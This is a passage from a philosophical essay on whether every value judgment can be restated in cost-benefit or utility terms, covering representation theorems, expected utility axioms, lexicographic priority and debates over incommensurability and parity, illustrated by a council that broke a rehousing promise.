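# Whether every value judgment can be restated in one quantitative language

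## What it means to translate one value language into another

A value language is a vocabulary for judging actions and institutions, together with the rules its users follow in applying it. The sentence "The council betrayed the tenants it had promised to rehouse" belongs to one such language. The languages of honour and legal rights are other examples, as is cost-benefit analysis. Economists, utilitarians and designers of AI systems often assume that an analyst could restate whatever matters in the complaint about the council as costs and benefits, or as utility, and lose nothing that should affect a decision. A single numerical language into which all the others could be translated in this way would be a quantitative metalanguage. Critics doubt that one exists. Some think numbers leave out promises and rights in particular, while others, among them the economist Glen Weyl, think every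 value language leaves something out.

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst adds up in money what everyone affected by a project would gain and lose, and recommends the project if the gains are larger. Analysts usually measure a gain by willingness to pay, according to a checklist for policy analysts in the Washington Monthly. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain the gain.

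A translation into these terms would have to keep everything a tenant conveys by saying the sentence. The tenant claims that the council gave its word, that the tenants relied on it (perhaps by moving out quietly when they could have stayed), and that the council then let them down when it could have done otherwise. The tenant also condemns the council and implies that it now owes these particular people something, if only an apology. Someone who lost an identical flat in a flood would be just as badly housed but would have none of these complaints. Yet the sentence alone does not settle what the council should have done. A person can think that the council betrayed the tenants and was right to do so because the money kept a hospital open.

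### Three grades of success

A translation can keep more or less of this. The three grades below are new, and their names are not standard terms in philosophy or economics.

- A same-verdict translation yields the same rankings and choices as the original judgment.
- A same-reason translation also keeps the grounds on which the original judgment rested.
- A same-meaning translation also lets its user apply the judgment to new cases as a competent speaker of the original would.

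Suppose, with invented figures, that the council promised flats to forty households and then sold the site to a developer. The sale brought in £5 million more than the rehousing scheme would have. The households lost flats worth £3 million to them and spent £1 million on removals and temporary lodgings. By this accounting, the sale produced a net gain of £1 million. If the tenant thinks the council should have kept its word, the translation has failed at the first grade.

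But the analyst has left out a harm that John Stuart Mill (1863) describes in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Mill argues that a convenient lie does harm far beyond the case at hand, because every departure from the truth weakens people's trust in one another's word, and most of social well-being depends on that trust. A broken promise has the same effect. If the tenants of the next estate now refuse to move without a lawyer, and the delay costs £2 million, the sale ends up £1 million behind, and the analyst's calculation matches the tenant's judgment.

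They agree for different reasons. The tenant objects to how the council treated the people it had made a promise to, while the entry that changed the result of the sum concerns the council's future dealings with somebody else. Suppose the council hushed the matter up and no other estate ever heard of it. The £2 million would drop out of the sum and the sale would come out ahead again, but the tenant would think the betrayal as bad as before, or worse for the concealment. A utilitarian can answer, often correctly, that secrets leak and that officials who permit themselves hidden breaches grow careless about open ones. But this answer restores the verdict by adding further consequences, and the tenant's objection never rested on consequences of that kind.

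The analyst can do better by entering the broken promise itself as a cost, say £2 million, whether or not anybody hears of it. This restatement may well reach the second grade, since it counts the same thing against the sale as the tenant did. Whether duties in general can be entered this way is a separate, large question. The analyst still needs a way to tell when the entry applies. Fire might destroy the new flats a week before the move. A new council might take office after campaigning openly against the scheme. The official might have had no authority to make the promise, or half the tenants might have accepted cash instead. A competent speaker of English will call some of these cases betrayals and others bad luck or a fair settlement, and will argue about the rest in a way that other speakers can follow. The analyst has to ask such a speaker each time. "Betrayed" is what philosophers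 call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once, and they disagree about whether anyone could state, in neutral terms, the rule for applying such a word.

How much this last failure matters depends on how the translation is used. For one decision about one site, a translation that gives the same verdict may be enough. It becomes a problem when the analysis is supposed to replace the tenants' vocabulary, because then nobody who still uses that vocabulary is left to consult.

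### What utility numbers record

"Utility" has had two meanings, and confusing them makes translation look easier than it is. For the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, it meant happiness or pleasure. In modern decision theory, it is a number that represents a person's preferences, with preferred options getting higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes how economists in the 1930s tried to remove psychological hedonism from their subject. Frank Ramsey had already treated preferences as basic and fitted utility numbers to them in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did the same in 1944.

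These numbers can carry more or less information, and ordinal utilities record only how options rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 express that ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. Averaging ordinal utilities is therefore a mistake. If one gamble gives an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four options the same but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

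Cardinal utility is a set of numbers whose differences are also meaningful, so one gain can be larger than another. The standard way to get these numbers is to offer gambles. If the traveller finds Bangkok for certain as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could have the values 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Representation theorems state which preferences allow such numbers. Comparing one person's numbers with another's takes further assumptions.

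In this modern sense, utility gives a same-verdict translation almost by definition. If a housing officer ranks keeping the promise above selling the site, keeping it gets the higher number. The numbers would be the same whether the officer ranked it higher out of respect for the promise, fondness for the tenants, or fear of the local newspaper. So the fact that utility numbers fit a judgment is no evidence that the judgment was based on anything like happiness, or even benefit.

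### Object language and metalanguage

The word "metalanguage" comes from logic. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, showed that a language able to discuss the truth of its own sentences falls into contradiction through sentences such as "this sentence is not true". His remedy was to use two languages. The object language is the one under discussion, and the metalanguage is the one used to discuss it. In an English textbook of French, French is the object language and English the metalanguage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* states the main requirement, which is that the metalanguage must be able to express everything the object language can.

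Applied to ethics, that test is severe. A quantitative metalanguage would need a counterpart for every sentence of every value language, so it would fail if the tenant's sentence alone had none. Which grade of counterpart it would need is a separate question. Tarski also described a relation called interpretation, which pairs the terms of two languages so that the sentences people may assert in one correspond to those they may assert in the other. This is close to same-verdict translation, because it matches what speakers may assert but not why they may assert it.

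Tarski also stressed that the labels "object language" and "metalanguage" are relative. A metalanguage becomes an object language when someone discusses it in a third language. Economists can discuss the tenants' talk of betrayal in terms of costs, and the tenants can discuss the economists' report in terms of promises, complaining that it put a price on something that was not for sale. So using one language to discuss another doesn't show that the first ranks above the second. The analogy shouldn't be taken further than this, because Tarski's proofs concern formal languages and the definition of truth, and don't settle whether "betrayed" has an equivalent in pounds.

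### One value, one scale, one vocabulary

Someone who says that everything comes down to costs and benefits may mean that there is only one value, that all values can be placed on one scale, or that all talk about value can be translated into one vocabulary. People often defend one of these claims and assume they have established the others.

Value monism is the claim that there is only one basic value. A monist who takes that value to be pleasure must hold that friendship and knowledge are good only because of the pleasure they bring. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to one another or to a master value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, and that the dispute is over whether a single value underlies them. Michael Stocker and Bernard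 Williams argue for pluralism from the fact that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what the choice gave up, which would be odd if the better option simply contained more of the same value. Thomas Hurka replies that a monist can also make sense of regret. If ten units of pleasure go to one person when five could have gone to another, there is still reason to regret that the second person got none. This explains why one might feel sorry for the second person, but it doesn't obviously explain why the tenants would still have a claim on the council after a justified sale, which is what Stocker and Williams would want explained.

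A pluralist can accept a single scale. James Griffin argued that a "super-scale" needs no "super-value", because people rank quite different goods by how much they are worth to a life, and the quantities come from the rankings. Stocker compares a day on the beach with a day of philosophy by asking which would be better spent, without supposing that both contain some common ingredient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is doubtful, since it is hard to see what "worth to one's life" could be if it isn't a master value. This doubt has force against anyone who uses the scale to explain why one good outranks another, but it is much weaker against a pluralist who uses the scale only to record rankings reached on other grounds, which is all that ordinal utility requires. Other pluralists reject the scale. Elizabeth Anderson argues that choosing among goods requires giving each its due, and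 that parents who ranked their children's value on a common scale would have misunderstood what it is to love them.

The claim about vocabulary is also separate, because a monist need not want people to speak in terms of the one value. Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea with the calculations already done. He thought that people should ordinarily follow such rules and appeal to utility when the rules conflict. A utilitarian council could therefore keep talking about promises and betrayal.

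Rejecting the claim about vocabulary does not commit anyone to relativism either, the view that value judgments are true only relative to a culture or a person. Whether the council betrayed its tenants can have a correct answer even if nobody can put the question in other words. The history of science offers a parallel. Thomas Kuhn called theories on either side of a scientific revolution "incommensurable", meaning in his later work that their terms resist translation. (Philosophers of value use the word differently, for options that resist ranking.) Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet circling the earth, so the Copernican statement that planets orbit the sun made no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn insisted that such theories remain comparable, and that a historian comes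 to understand the older one by becoming bilingual. An economist can likewise learn what the tenants mean by betrayal, a tenant can learn to read a cost-benefit table, and each can find the other mistaken. Kuhn's example supports comparison without translation, but he also denied that any shared measure could show one theory to be closer to the truth, so a defender of objective values would need other arguments for their objectivity.

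### The case for a common language, and the case against

The argument for a common language begins with the need to settle moral conflicts. Mill wrote that when moral rules all claim independent authority, there is no "common umpire" between them, and people fall back on their own desires. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2013), in *Deep Pragmatism*, gives a modern version in which two tribes of herders, one collectivist and one individualist, move onto the same pasture. Each has a morality that works well at home, but to live together they need a "common currency", which Greene finds in impartial concern for everyone's happiness. A common measure also makes inconsistency easier to catch. If a council spends ten times as much to spare one estate a hardship as it spends to spare another the same hardship, it will have to explain why. Trade-offs become visible too, since setting £5 million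 against the tenants' losses shows that either choice gives something up. A common measure also lets outsiders check the analysis, provided that the analysts say what they left out, which the Washington Monthly checklist treats as one test of a good analysis. Even the pluralist Charles Taylor (1982), in *The Diversity of Goods*, grants that utilitarianism appealed to people in large part because it seemed to meet the standards of rational proof that modern science had made familiar.

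Opponents reply that the proposed common currency is itself one of the moral views in dispute. A reviewer of Greene in the New Statesman observes that maximising happiness conflicts with the ordinary morality of individual rights and special obligations to particular people. The council's obligation to its tenants is one of these special obligations. Greene concedes that the common currency will sometimes feel like a demand to "betray certain ideals", and accepts this as a consequence of having one. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects that the method moves political conflict into quiet offices and puts on one scale things that nobody has any experience of measuring together. The political scientist Charles W. Anderson (1979), in *The Place of Principles in Policy Analysis*, argues that it is wrong to treat standards of judgment as the policy maker's preferences, because any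 defensible appraisal has to address authority, justice and efficiency. Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the underlying premise that people can't rationally weigh two considerations without a third to measure them by "utterly baseless", since people weigh beauty against expense all the time. If Williams is right, the council could account for its decision by giving its reasons in public, in the tenants' own terms, but it would have no single figure to show how much it had given up for their sake.

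## When a ranking can be written as numbers

Even if Williams is right that people can weigh one consideration against another without measuring both by a third, a common measure may still be available afterwards. If the council can rank all its options, in most cases somebody can assign the options numbers that reproduce the ranking, however the council arrived at it. The theorems that establish this are the strongest formal support for a quantitative metalanguage.

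A ranking here specifies, for every pair of options, whether each is at least as good as the other. It must be complete, meaning that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Whether people can really compare every pair is a separate dispute. The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and it represents the ranking if A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B.

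### From a list to a scale

Any ranking of a finite number of options can be written as numbers, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. The worst option, or options if several tie, gets the number 1. The worst of those remaining gets 2, and so on until every option has a number. Suppose a housing officer thinks that giving the forty households nothing is worst, that a cash settlement and a year in temporary flats tie for next worst, that flats across town are better, and that flats on the old site are best. In that order, the options get the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

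An infinite set of options may have no worst member, so the procedure needs a different starting point. If the options can be listed as first, second and so on, the set is countable, and they can be numbered one at a time. The first option gets 0. If the second is better, it gets 1/2. If the third falls between them, it gets 1/4, and if the fourth is worse than all of these, it gets −1/2. An option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. There is always room for the next option, because between any two numbers there is another. Every option has a place in the list, so it gets its number after finitely many steps, and that number ranks it correctly against every earlier option.

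The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so numbers can't represent a ranking that lacks either property. Someone who weighs several values can easily end up with such a ranking. Suppose the officer compares three building sites by cost, speed and closeness to the tenants' old homes, and prefers one site to another if it wins on at least two of the three. The order from best to worst is A then B then C on cost, B then C then A on speed, and C then A then B on closeness. The officer therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the ranking is not transitive.

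Most people break transitivity when they answer enough questions. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a questionnaire that used 36 questions to compare nine holiday packages two at a time. Of about 1,300 sets of answers, only 15 per cent were free of cycles and other violations. A quarter of the participants were inconsistent about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have what they started with and less money. Osborne and Rubinstein also report that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out their cycles, and to change their answers. The utility function then represents the corrected ranking, since the original could not be written as numbers.

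### Absolute priority

Some rankings are complete and transitive but have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. One good has absolute priority, and the other matters only when two options are exactly equal in the first. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the example to a 1954 footnote by the economist Gérard Debreu. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a version in which the lesser good needs only two levels.

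Suppose the council ranks building plans by the floor area they give the forty households, and breaks exact ties by whether a plan includes a playground. Floor area can be any number of square metres between 0 and 5,000, including numbers with decimals that never end. Assuming that a utility function represents this ranking leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. At any given floor area, the plan with a playground is better than the plan without one, so it has a higher utility. There is therefore an interval on the number line between the two utilities.
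2. A plan with more floor area and no playground beats a plan with less floor area and a playground. So the whole interval for the larger area lies above the whole interval for the smaller one, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval, however short, contains a fraction. Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, each floor area now has a fraction of its own.
4. There are too few fractions to go round. Fractions can be put in a sequence, for instance by the sum of their top and bottom numbers. Georg Cantor proved that the numbers between two limits cannot, because given any sequence of decimals, one can write down a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

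Each floor area requires a jump in utility, but the number line has room for only countably many jumps that don't overlap. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever one option is better than another, some benchmark lies between them or ties with one of them. In the council's ranking, nothing lies between a plan with a playground and the same plan without one, so every floor area would need its own benchmark, and a countable set doesn't contain enough of them.

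Debreu also proved that a ranking of bundles of goods has a utility function if it is continuous, meaning that a strict preference still holds after sufficiently small changes to either option. The council's ranking fails this condition when the lesser good also varies continuously. If playground size broke ties, a plan with 3,000 square metres of floor area and a large playground would beat one with the same floor area and a small playground, but any reduction in the first plan's floor area, however small, would reverse the result.

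In practice nobody measures floor area to infinitely many decimal places, and with a finite number of options, a weight can reproduce the priority. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants above all to sit far back, and within a row wants to sit near the exit on the left. Multiplying the row number by 50, subtracting the column number and adding 1 gives a score that ranks all 2,000 seats correctly. A weight of 50 is large enough because moving along a row changes the score by at most 49.

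An analyst can treat promises the same way. If the council puts every household ahead of any saving, and the possible savings run in whole pounds up to £10 million, the analyst can score 10,000,001 for each household rehoused and 1 for each pound saved. For savings in that range, the scores match the council's rule. But if a developer offers a deal that saves £20 million and leaves one household without a flat, the deal scores higher than keeping the promise, even though the council would reject it under its rule. The analyst chose the weight to exceed the largest saving originally possible, but a reader who saw it in a report might think the council had priced a broken promise at about £10 million.

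A single number can express the view that no amount of money makes up for failing to rehouse one household, provided that households come in whole units. One formula that does this adds s/(1 + s) to the number of households rehoused, where s is the saving in millions of pounds. A saving of £1 million adds 0.5 and one of £99 million adds 0.99, but no saving adds as much as 1, the amount added by one more household. Giving one good absolute priority rules out a utility function only when that good varies continuously. Showing that rights or promises outrank money is therefore not enough to show that they can't be written as utility.

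Rankings like Debreu's can still be represented numerically, but in more complicated ways. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that an ordered list of numbers can represent rankings in general, with lists compared entry by entry like words in a dictionary. A plan with 3,000 square metres and a playground becomes (3000, 1), which ranks above (3000, 0) and below (3001, 0). An additional axiom, which Chipman called substitution, reduces the list to one entry. Another method keeps one number per option but uses a larger number system. Rizza, at the University of East Anglia, studies utility functions whose values need not be ordinary real numbers. Such a system can contain quantities so small that no finite number of them adds up to 1, and a playground could be worth one of those. Both methods let the defender of a quantitative metalanguage restate the ranking mathematically,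 but neither gives an exchange rate between floor area and playgrounds, which is what most people want a common measure for.

### Adding gambles

The numbers so far are ordinal. To get cardinal utilities, whose differences also carry information, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked at how a person ranks gambles. A gamble is any option with known probabilities of different outcomes, such as a lawsuit with a 60 per cent chance of success. Stefánsson sets out a version of their axioms in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. In words, they are:

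- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability, above 0 and below 1, at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
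- Reduction: only the final probability of each outcome matters, however many stages the gamble has.

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theorem, if a person's ranking meets these conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that one gamble ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem concerns only one person's ranking, but Harsanyi later extended the approach to whole societies, and computer scientists have adapted the axioms to rewards for AI systems.

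The officer's best outcome, flats on the old site, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, nothing for the tenants, gets 0. The officer finds flats across town exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of flats on the old site and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, so their utility is 0.8. The officer finds a cash settlement as good as a 30 per cent chance of the old site and a 70 per cent chance of nothing, so its utility is 0.3.

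The council must now choose between negotiating with the developer, which gives an even chance of flats across town or cash, and going to court, which gives a 60 per cent chance of the old site and otherwise nothing. By independence, the officer can replace each outcome of the negotiation with the gamble that is equally good. Half the time this gives an 80 per cent chance of the old site, and half the time a 30 per cent chance, which makes 55 per cent overall. Going to court is better because it gives 60 per cent. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the theorem the same way, by replacing every gamble with an equally good one between the best and worst outcomes. The expected utility of the original gamble is the chance of the best outcome in its replacement.

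As with the holidays, the choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. The officer could equally assign a utility of 20 to the tenants getting nothing and 120 to the old site. Flats across town, four-fifths of the way up, would then get 100, and cash would get 50. Negotiating would score 75 and going to court 80, so going to court is still the better choice. The new scale multiplies every old number by 100 and adds 20, and since the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, the same happens to every expected utility. On either scale, the step from cash to flats across town is two and a half times the step from there to the old site. But flats across town have twice the utility of cash on the new scale and about 2.7 times on the old one, so it means nothing to call them twice as good. A change that merely keeps the four outcomes in order, such as taking square roots, can reverse the choice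 between gambles, so it isn't allowed.

Continuity is the one axiom of the five that conflicts with absolute priority. Suppose the council refuses to accept any chance of rehousing one household fewer in order to save money. It prefers forty households rehoused and £1 million saved to forty households and no saving, and prefers that in turn to thirty-nine households and no saving. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be as good as the middle one, but the council rejects every such gamble. Used as a cardinal utility, the formula with s/(1 + s) would recommend some of the gambles the council rejects. For example, it gives 40 to the middle outcome and 40.485 to a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 1 per cent chance of the worst.

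Stefánsson discusses a similar objection, that many people would refuse any gamble between losing their life and winning £10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which carries a small risk of death. Similar reasoning applies to the council. Builders go bankrupt and surveyors make mistakes, so every plan carries some chance of a broken promise. A council that put any reduction in that chance ahead of all money would spend its whole budget on reducing it. Absolute priority under risk is therefore hard to follow in practice, but it isn't inconsistent. For someone who holds it, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives ordered lists of expected utilities that preserve the ranking of gambles.

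Independence has met more resistance, much of it from experiments. In one that Osborne and Rubinstein report, 7,932 students chose between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and then between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Each option in the first pair is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the second, so independence requires the same preference in both. But 44 per cent chose the chance of $4,000 in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second. Only about 51 per cent answered consistently with the theory. Osborne and Rubinstein say they share the preferences of the 44 per cent and see nothing wrong with them.

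Defenders of the theory have two replies. The first is that people who give these answers have made a mistake. Leonard Savage, who founded a later version of expected utility theory, gave the inconsistent answers to a similar pair of questions and then changed his mind to fit the axioms. The second is that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $3,000, so the analyst should list "nothing, plus disappointment" as a separate outcome. Either reply can save expected utility theory, but both weaken the idea that it translates the person's verdict into numbers. The first replaces the original verdict with a different one, and the second keeps it but requires the analyst to look into the person's reasons to find out what the outcomes are.

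### What the number means

On the usual reading, utilities summarise a person's preferences and don't explain them. Stefánsson points out that the theorem shows only that a person can be represented as maximising expected utility, and that the utilities need not correspond to anything the person recognises. The analyst chose 0.8 for flats across town and 0.3 for cash to fit the officer's preferences, so the numbers don't explain why the officer prefers the flats. As with ordinal utilities, an officer with quite different motives could get the same numbers.

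Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is, but this makes little difference to this point. Some economists identify preferences with choices, a view that Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended for empirical economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. If preferences are judgments, the officer's preference for flats across town can explain a decision to build there, but the number attached to that preference adds nothing to the explanation.

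Cardinal utilities also combine how good an outcome is with how a person feels about risk. The officer's 0.8 for flats across town might mean that they are nearly as good as flats on the old site, or that the officer hates gambling with other people's homes and would demand very good odds before trying for the old site. The theorem gives no way to tell which. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with the older notion of utility without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If Arrow was right, the officer's numbers can't measure how good the flats are apart from any gamble, because no such quantity exists.

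Treating them as a measure of that kind also leads to implausible results. Many people turn down small bets that slightly favour them. If the reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, the decline compounds quickly over larger sums. Stefánsson reports a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin that someone who always refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich they are, must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone would refuse that, so diminishing value can't explain people's caution about the small bets, even where a utility function fits those bets.

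The theorems therefore provide same-verdict translation. Economists such as Milton Friedman and Harsanyi have replied to criticisms of this sort that the theory is meant to represent and predict choices, and need not capture what goes on in people's heads. A council can make a similar reply. It has to do something about the site, and if the numbers rank the options as the officer does, it can choose what the officer thinks best by picking the highest number, without knowing the officer's reasons.

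This reply is stronger than it may look, because the numbers also rank options the officer hasn't judged. The officer's answers to two simple questions about gambles settled how to rank every possible gamble over the four outcomes, including legal strategies too complicated for anyone to judge directly. Stefánsson reports an objection from philosophers of economics that a utility can't justify a recommendation unless it exists independently of the choices the theory recommends. Here it does, at least in part, because the officer judged the simple gambles first and then used the independence assumption to extend those judgments to the lawsuit and the negotiation. An officer who accepts that assumption has a reason to follow the result, but one who shares Osborne and Rubinstein's doubts about it has much less reason to.

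The reply also depends on the outcomes staying the same. Suppose the developer offers flats across town on condition that the tenants never speak publicly about the sale. The officer assigned 0.8 to flats without that condition, and no calculation from the four existing numbers can produce a number for flats with it. The officer has to decide how much worse the condition makes the offer, and will probably do so by asking what the council promised and what it now owes the tenants.

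## Whether unlike goods can be ranked

What the council promised may not settle the matter. Flats across town would house the tenants better than a cash settlement would, but the flats come with a ban on discussing the sale, and cash would leave the tenants free to complain. The officer might think neither offer is better, yet not think they are equally good. The officer's ranking would then be incomplete, so no utility function could represent it. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They disagree about whether any such options exist, and much of the disagreement concerns one short argument.

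### The small improvement argument

Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Add another legal career, the same as the first but with a slightly higher salary. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out, has three premises:

1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
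2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.

It follows that the legal and musical careers are not equally good. If they were, the pay rise would make law better than music, just as adding a coin to one of two equally heavy parcels makes that parcel heavier than the other. But on the argument's premises, the pay rise does not make law better than music.

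Decision theorists first applied this reasoning to preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz and Derek Parfit later applied it to value. In Parfit's version, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize, and the second poet is slightly better than the first. Even if the first poet is no worse than the novelist, the second need not be better than the novelist.

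Few people doubt that a pay rise improves a legal career, but the general principle behind that judgment has critics. *Dimensions of Value*, by Hedden and Muñoz, defends the principle that if one thing is better than another in one respect and at least as good in every other, it is better overall. Ruth Chang objects that adding pleasure to a life can unbalance it and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance is then one of the respects that count, so the more pleasurable life is worse in at least one respect. Constantinescu also doubts that two mildly insightful extra lines would make a David Lodge novel any better. Hedden and Muñoz see no reason why the lines can't make the novel very slightly better if they make it more insightful.

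People accept that neither career is better, and that the pay rise doesn't put law ahead, because they can't see how to weigh a lawyer's income against a musician's artistic satisfaction. A little more income doesn't make the weighing easier. An opponent of incommensurability can therefore attack both claims at once by giving another explanation of why the careers are hard to compare.

### Ignorance and vagueness

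Perhaps unlike goods can be ranked, but people don't know enough to rank them. Suppose two sealed envelopes hold different sums of money. One holds more, but someone who can't tell which usually still can't tell after adding a pound to one of them. A career in law might likewise be better or worse than one in music without anyone knowing which.

Choosing between the two careers differs from choosing between sealed envelopes, because opening the envelopes would settle the question. A person could know every fact about both careers, down to the working hours and the quality of the orchestra, and still be unable to rank them. They would have to be missing the correct rate of exchange between income and artistic satisfaction, and it is hard to say what would make one rate correct. Parfit held that the imprecision would remain even "if we knew the full facts". He asserted this without proving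 it, but people who believe in a hidden ranking still need to explain what it consists of. Even if such a ranking exists, an analyst could not use it without a way to discover it.

Other philosophers think the difficulty comes from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. "Better" may have borderline cases too. On this view, it is indeterminate whether law is better than music. If the two were incommensurable, it would be plainly false that either is better or that they are equal.

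John Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. In a range of legal careers, the dismal ones are worse than a given musical career and the superb ones are better. If the careers in the middle are incommensurable with music, then somewhere above them there should be a legal career that is definitely not worse than music and is a borderline case of being better. But under Broome's "collapsing principle", if music is not better than law, and it is not determinately false that law is better than music, then law is better. The borderline career would therefore be better than music, and the incommensurable careers would have to end at an exact point, down to the last penny of salary. Since "better" is obviously vague, Broome concludes that the careers in the middle are borderline cases, not incommensurable ones.

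In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) share Broome's conclusion but give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and at some moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze, and it is not determinately false that it is heavier, so by the principle it is heavier. The statue is also definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not determinately false that it is lighter, so by the principle it is lighter. Its weight would then fall between the two, as though only part of the crown belonged to it.

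The vagueness view can do without Broome's principle. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, there is no need for incommensurability as well. Chang objects that hard cases feel different from borderline cases of vague words. People can settle a borderline case of baldness by drawing the line wherever they like, but someone choosing between law and music can't end the perplexity by stipulating what "better" means. People who disagree about which career is better also seem to disagree about something real.

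Dorr and colleagues answer with a long series of careers that alternates between law and music, with each kind improving slowly from terrible to excellent. Someone inclined to say that neither of two neighbouring careers is better will also be inclined to deny, at each step, that the later career is good and the earlier one is not. Together, these denials imply that if the excellent last career is good, so is the terrible first one, which is absurd. This is the standard puzzle about vague words, and it feels perplexing in much the same way as comparing law with music. The reply weakens Chang's appeal to how the cases feel, though it doesn't show that vagueness explains every hard comparison.

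### A fourth relation

Chang accepts the small improvement argument but denies that it makes the two careers incomparable. Two things are incomparable if nothing positive can be said about how they compare. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable, because things can be compared in more ways than people usually suppose. Chang proposes a fourth relation, called parity, besides better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity if they are comparable but neither was more creative and they were too different to be equally creative.

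Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is worse. Chang then assumes that a small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She applies this assumption at each step back up the series and concludes that every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

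This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, each step in the series can seem harmless even though the series starts with a clear case of comparability and ends with a clear case of its absence. Chang needs a reason to trust these steps that doesn't equally support the steps in the paradox.

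Parity matters most to people who, like Chang, think that justifying a choice requires comparing the options. Amartya Sen requires less, allowing a person to choose an option as long as no other available option is better. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist could then defend either choice, whether the careers were on a par or incomparable.

Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues that both positions make such choices look easier than they are. A hospital system has 1,000 patients with a disease and money to treat 500. Half have a serious form and would each gain one year of healthy life from treatment. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the sickest yields 500 years, and treating the others yields 1,000. Boot holds that need and benefit have no determinate weights here, and that calling the two policies imprecisely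 equal hides the fact that neither is fully justified. Chang distinguishes parity from any kind of equality, but appealing to parity would give the untreated patients much the same explanation, that nothing showed the other group's claim to be stronger.

If law and music are either on a par or incomparable, single numbers cannot represent the relation between their values, because a number can only be greater than, less than, or equal to another.

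### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues reject both parity and incomparability. They argue that if two things can both be assessed for goodness, then one is at least as good as the other, and that the same holds for every other comparative in ordinary language, such as "funnier" and "healthier."

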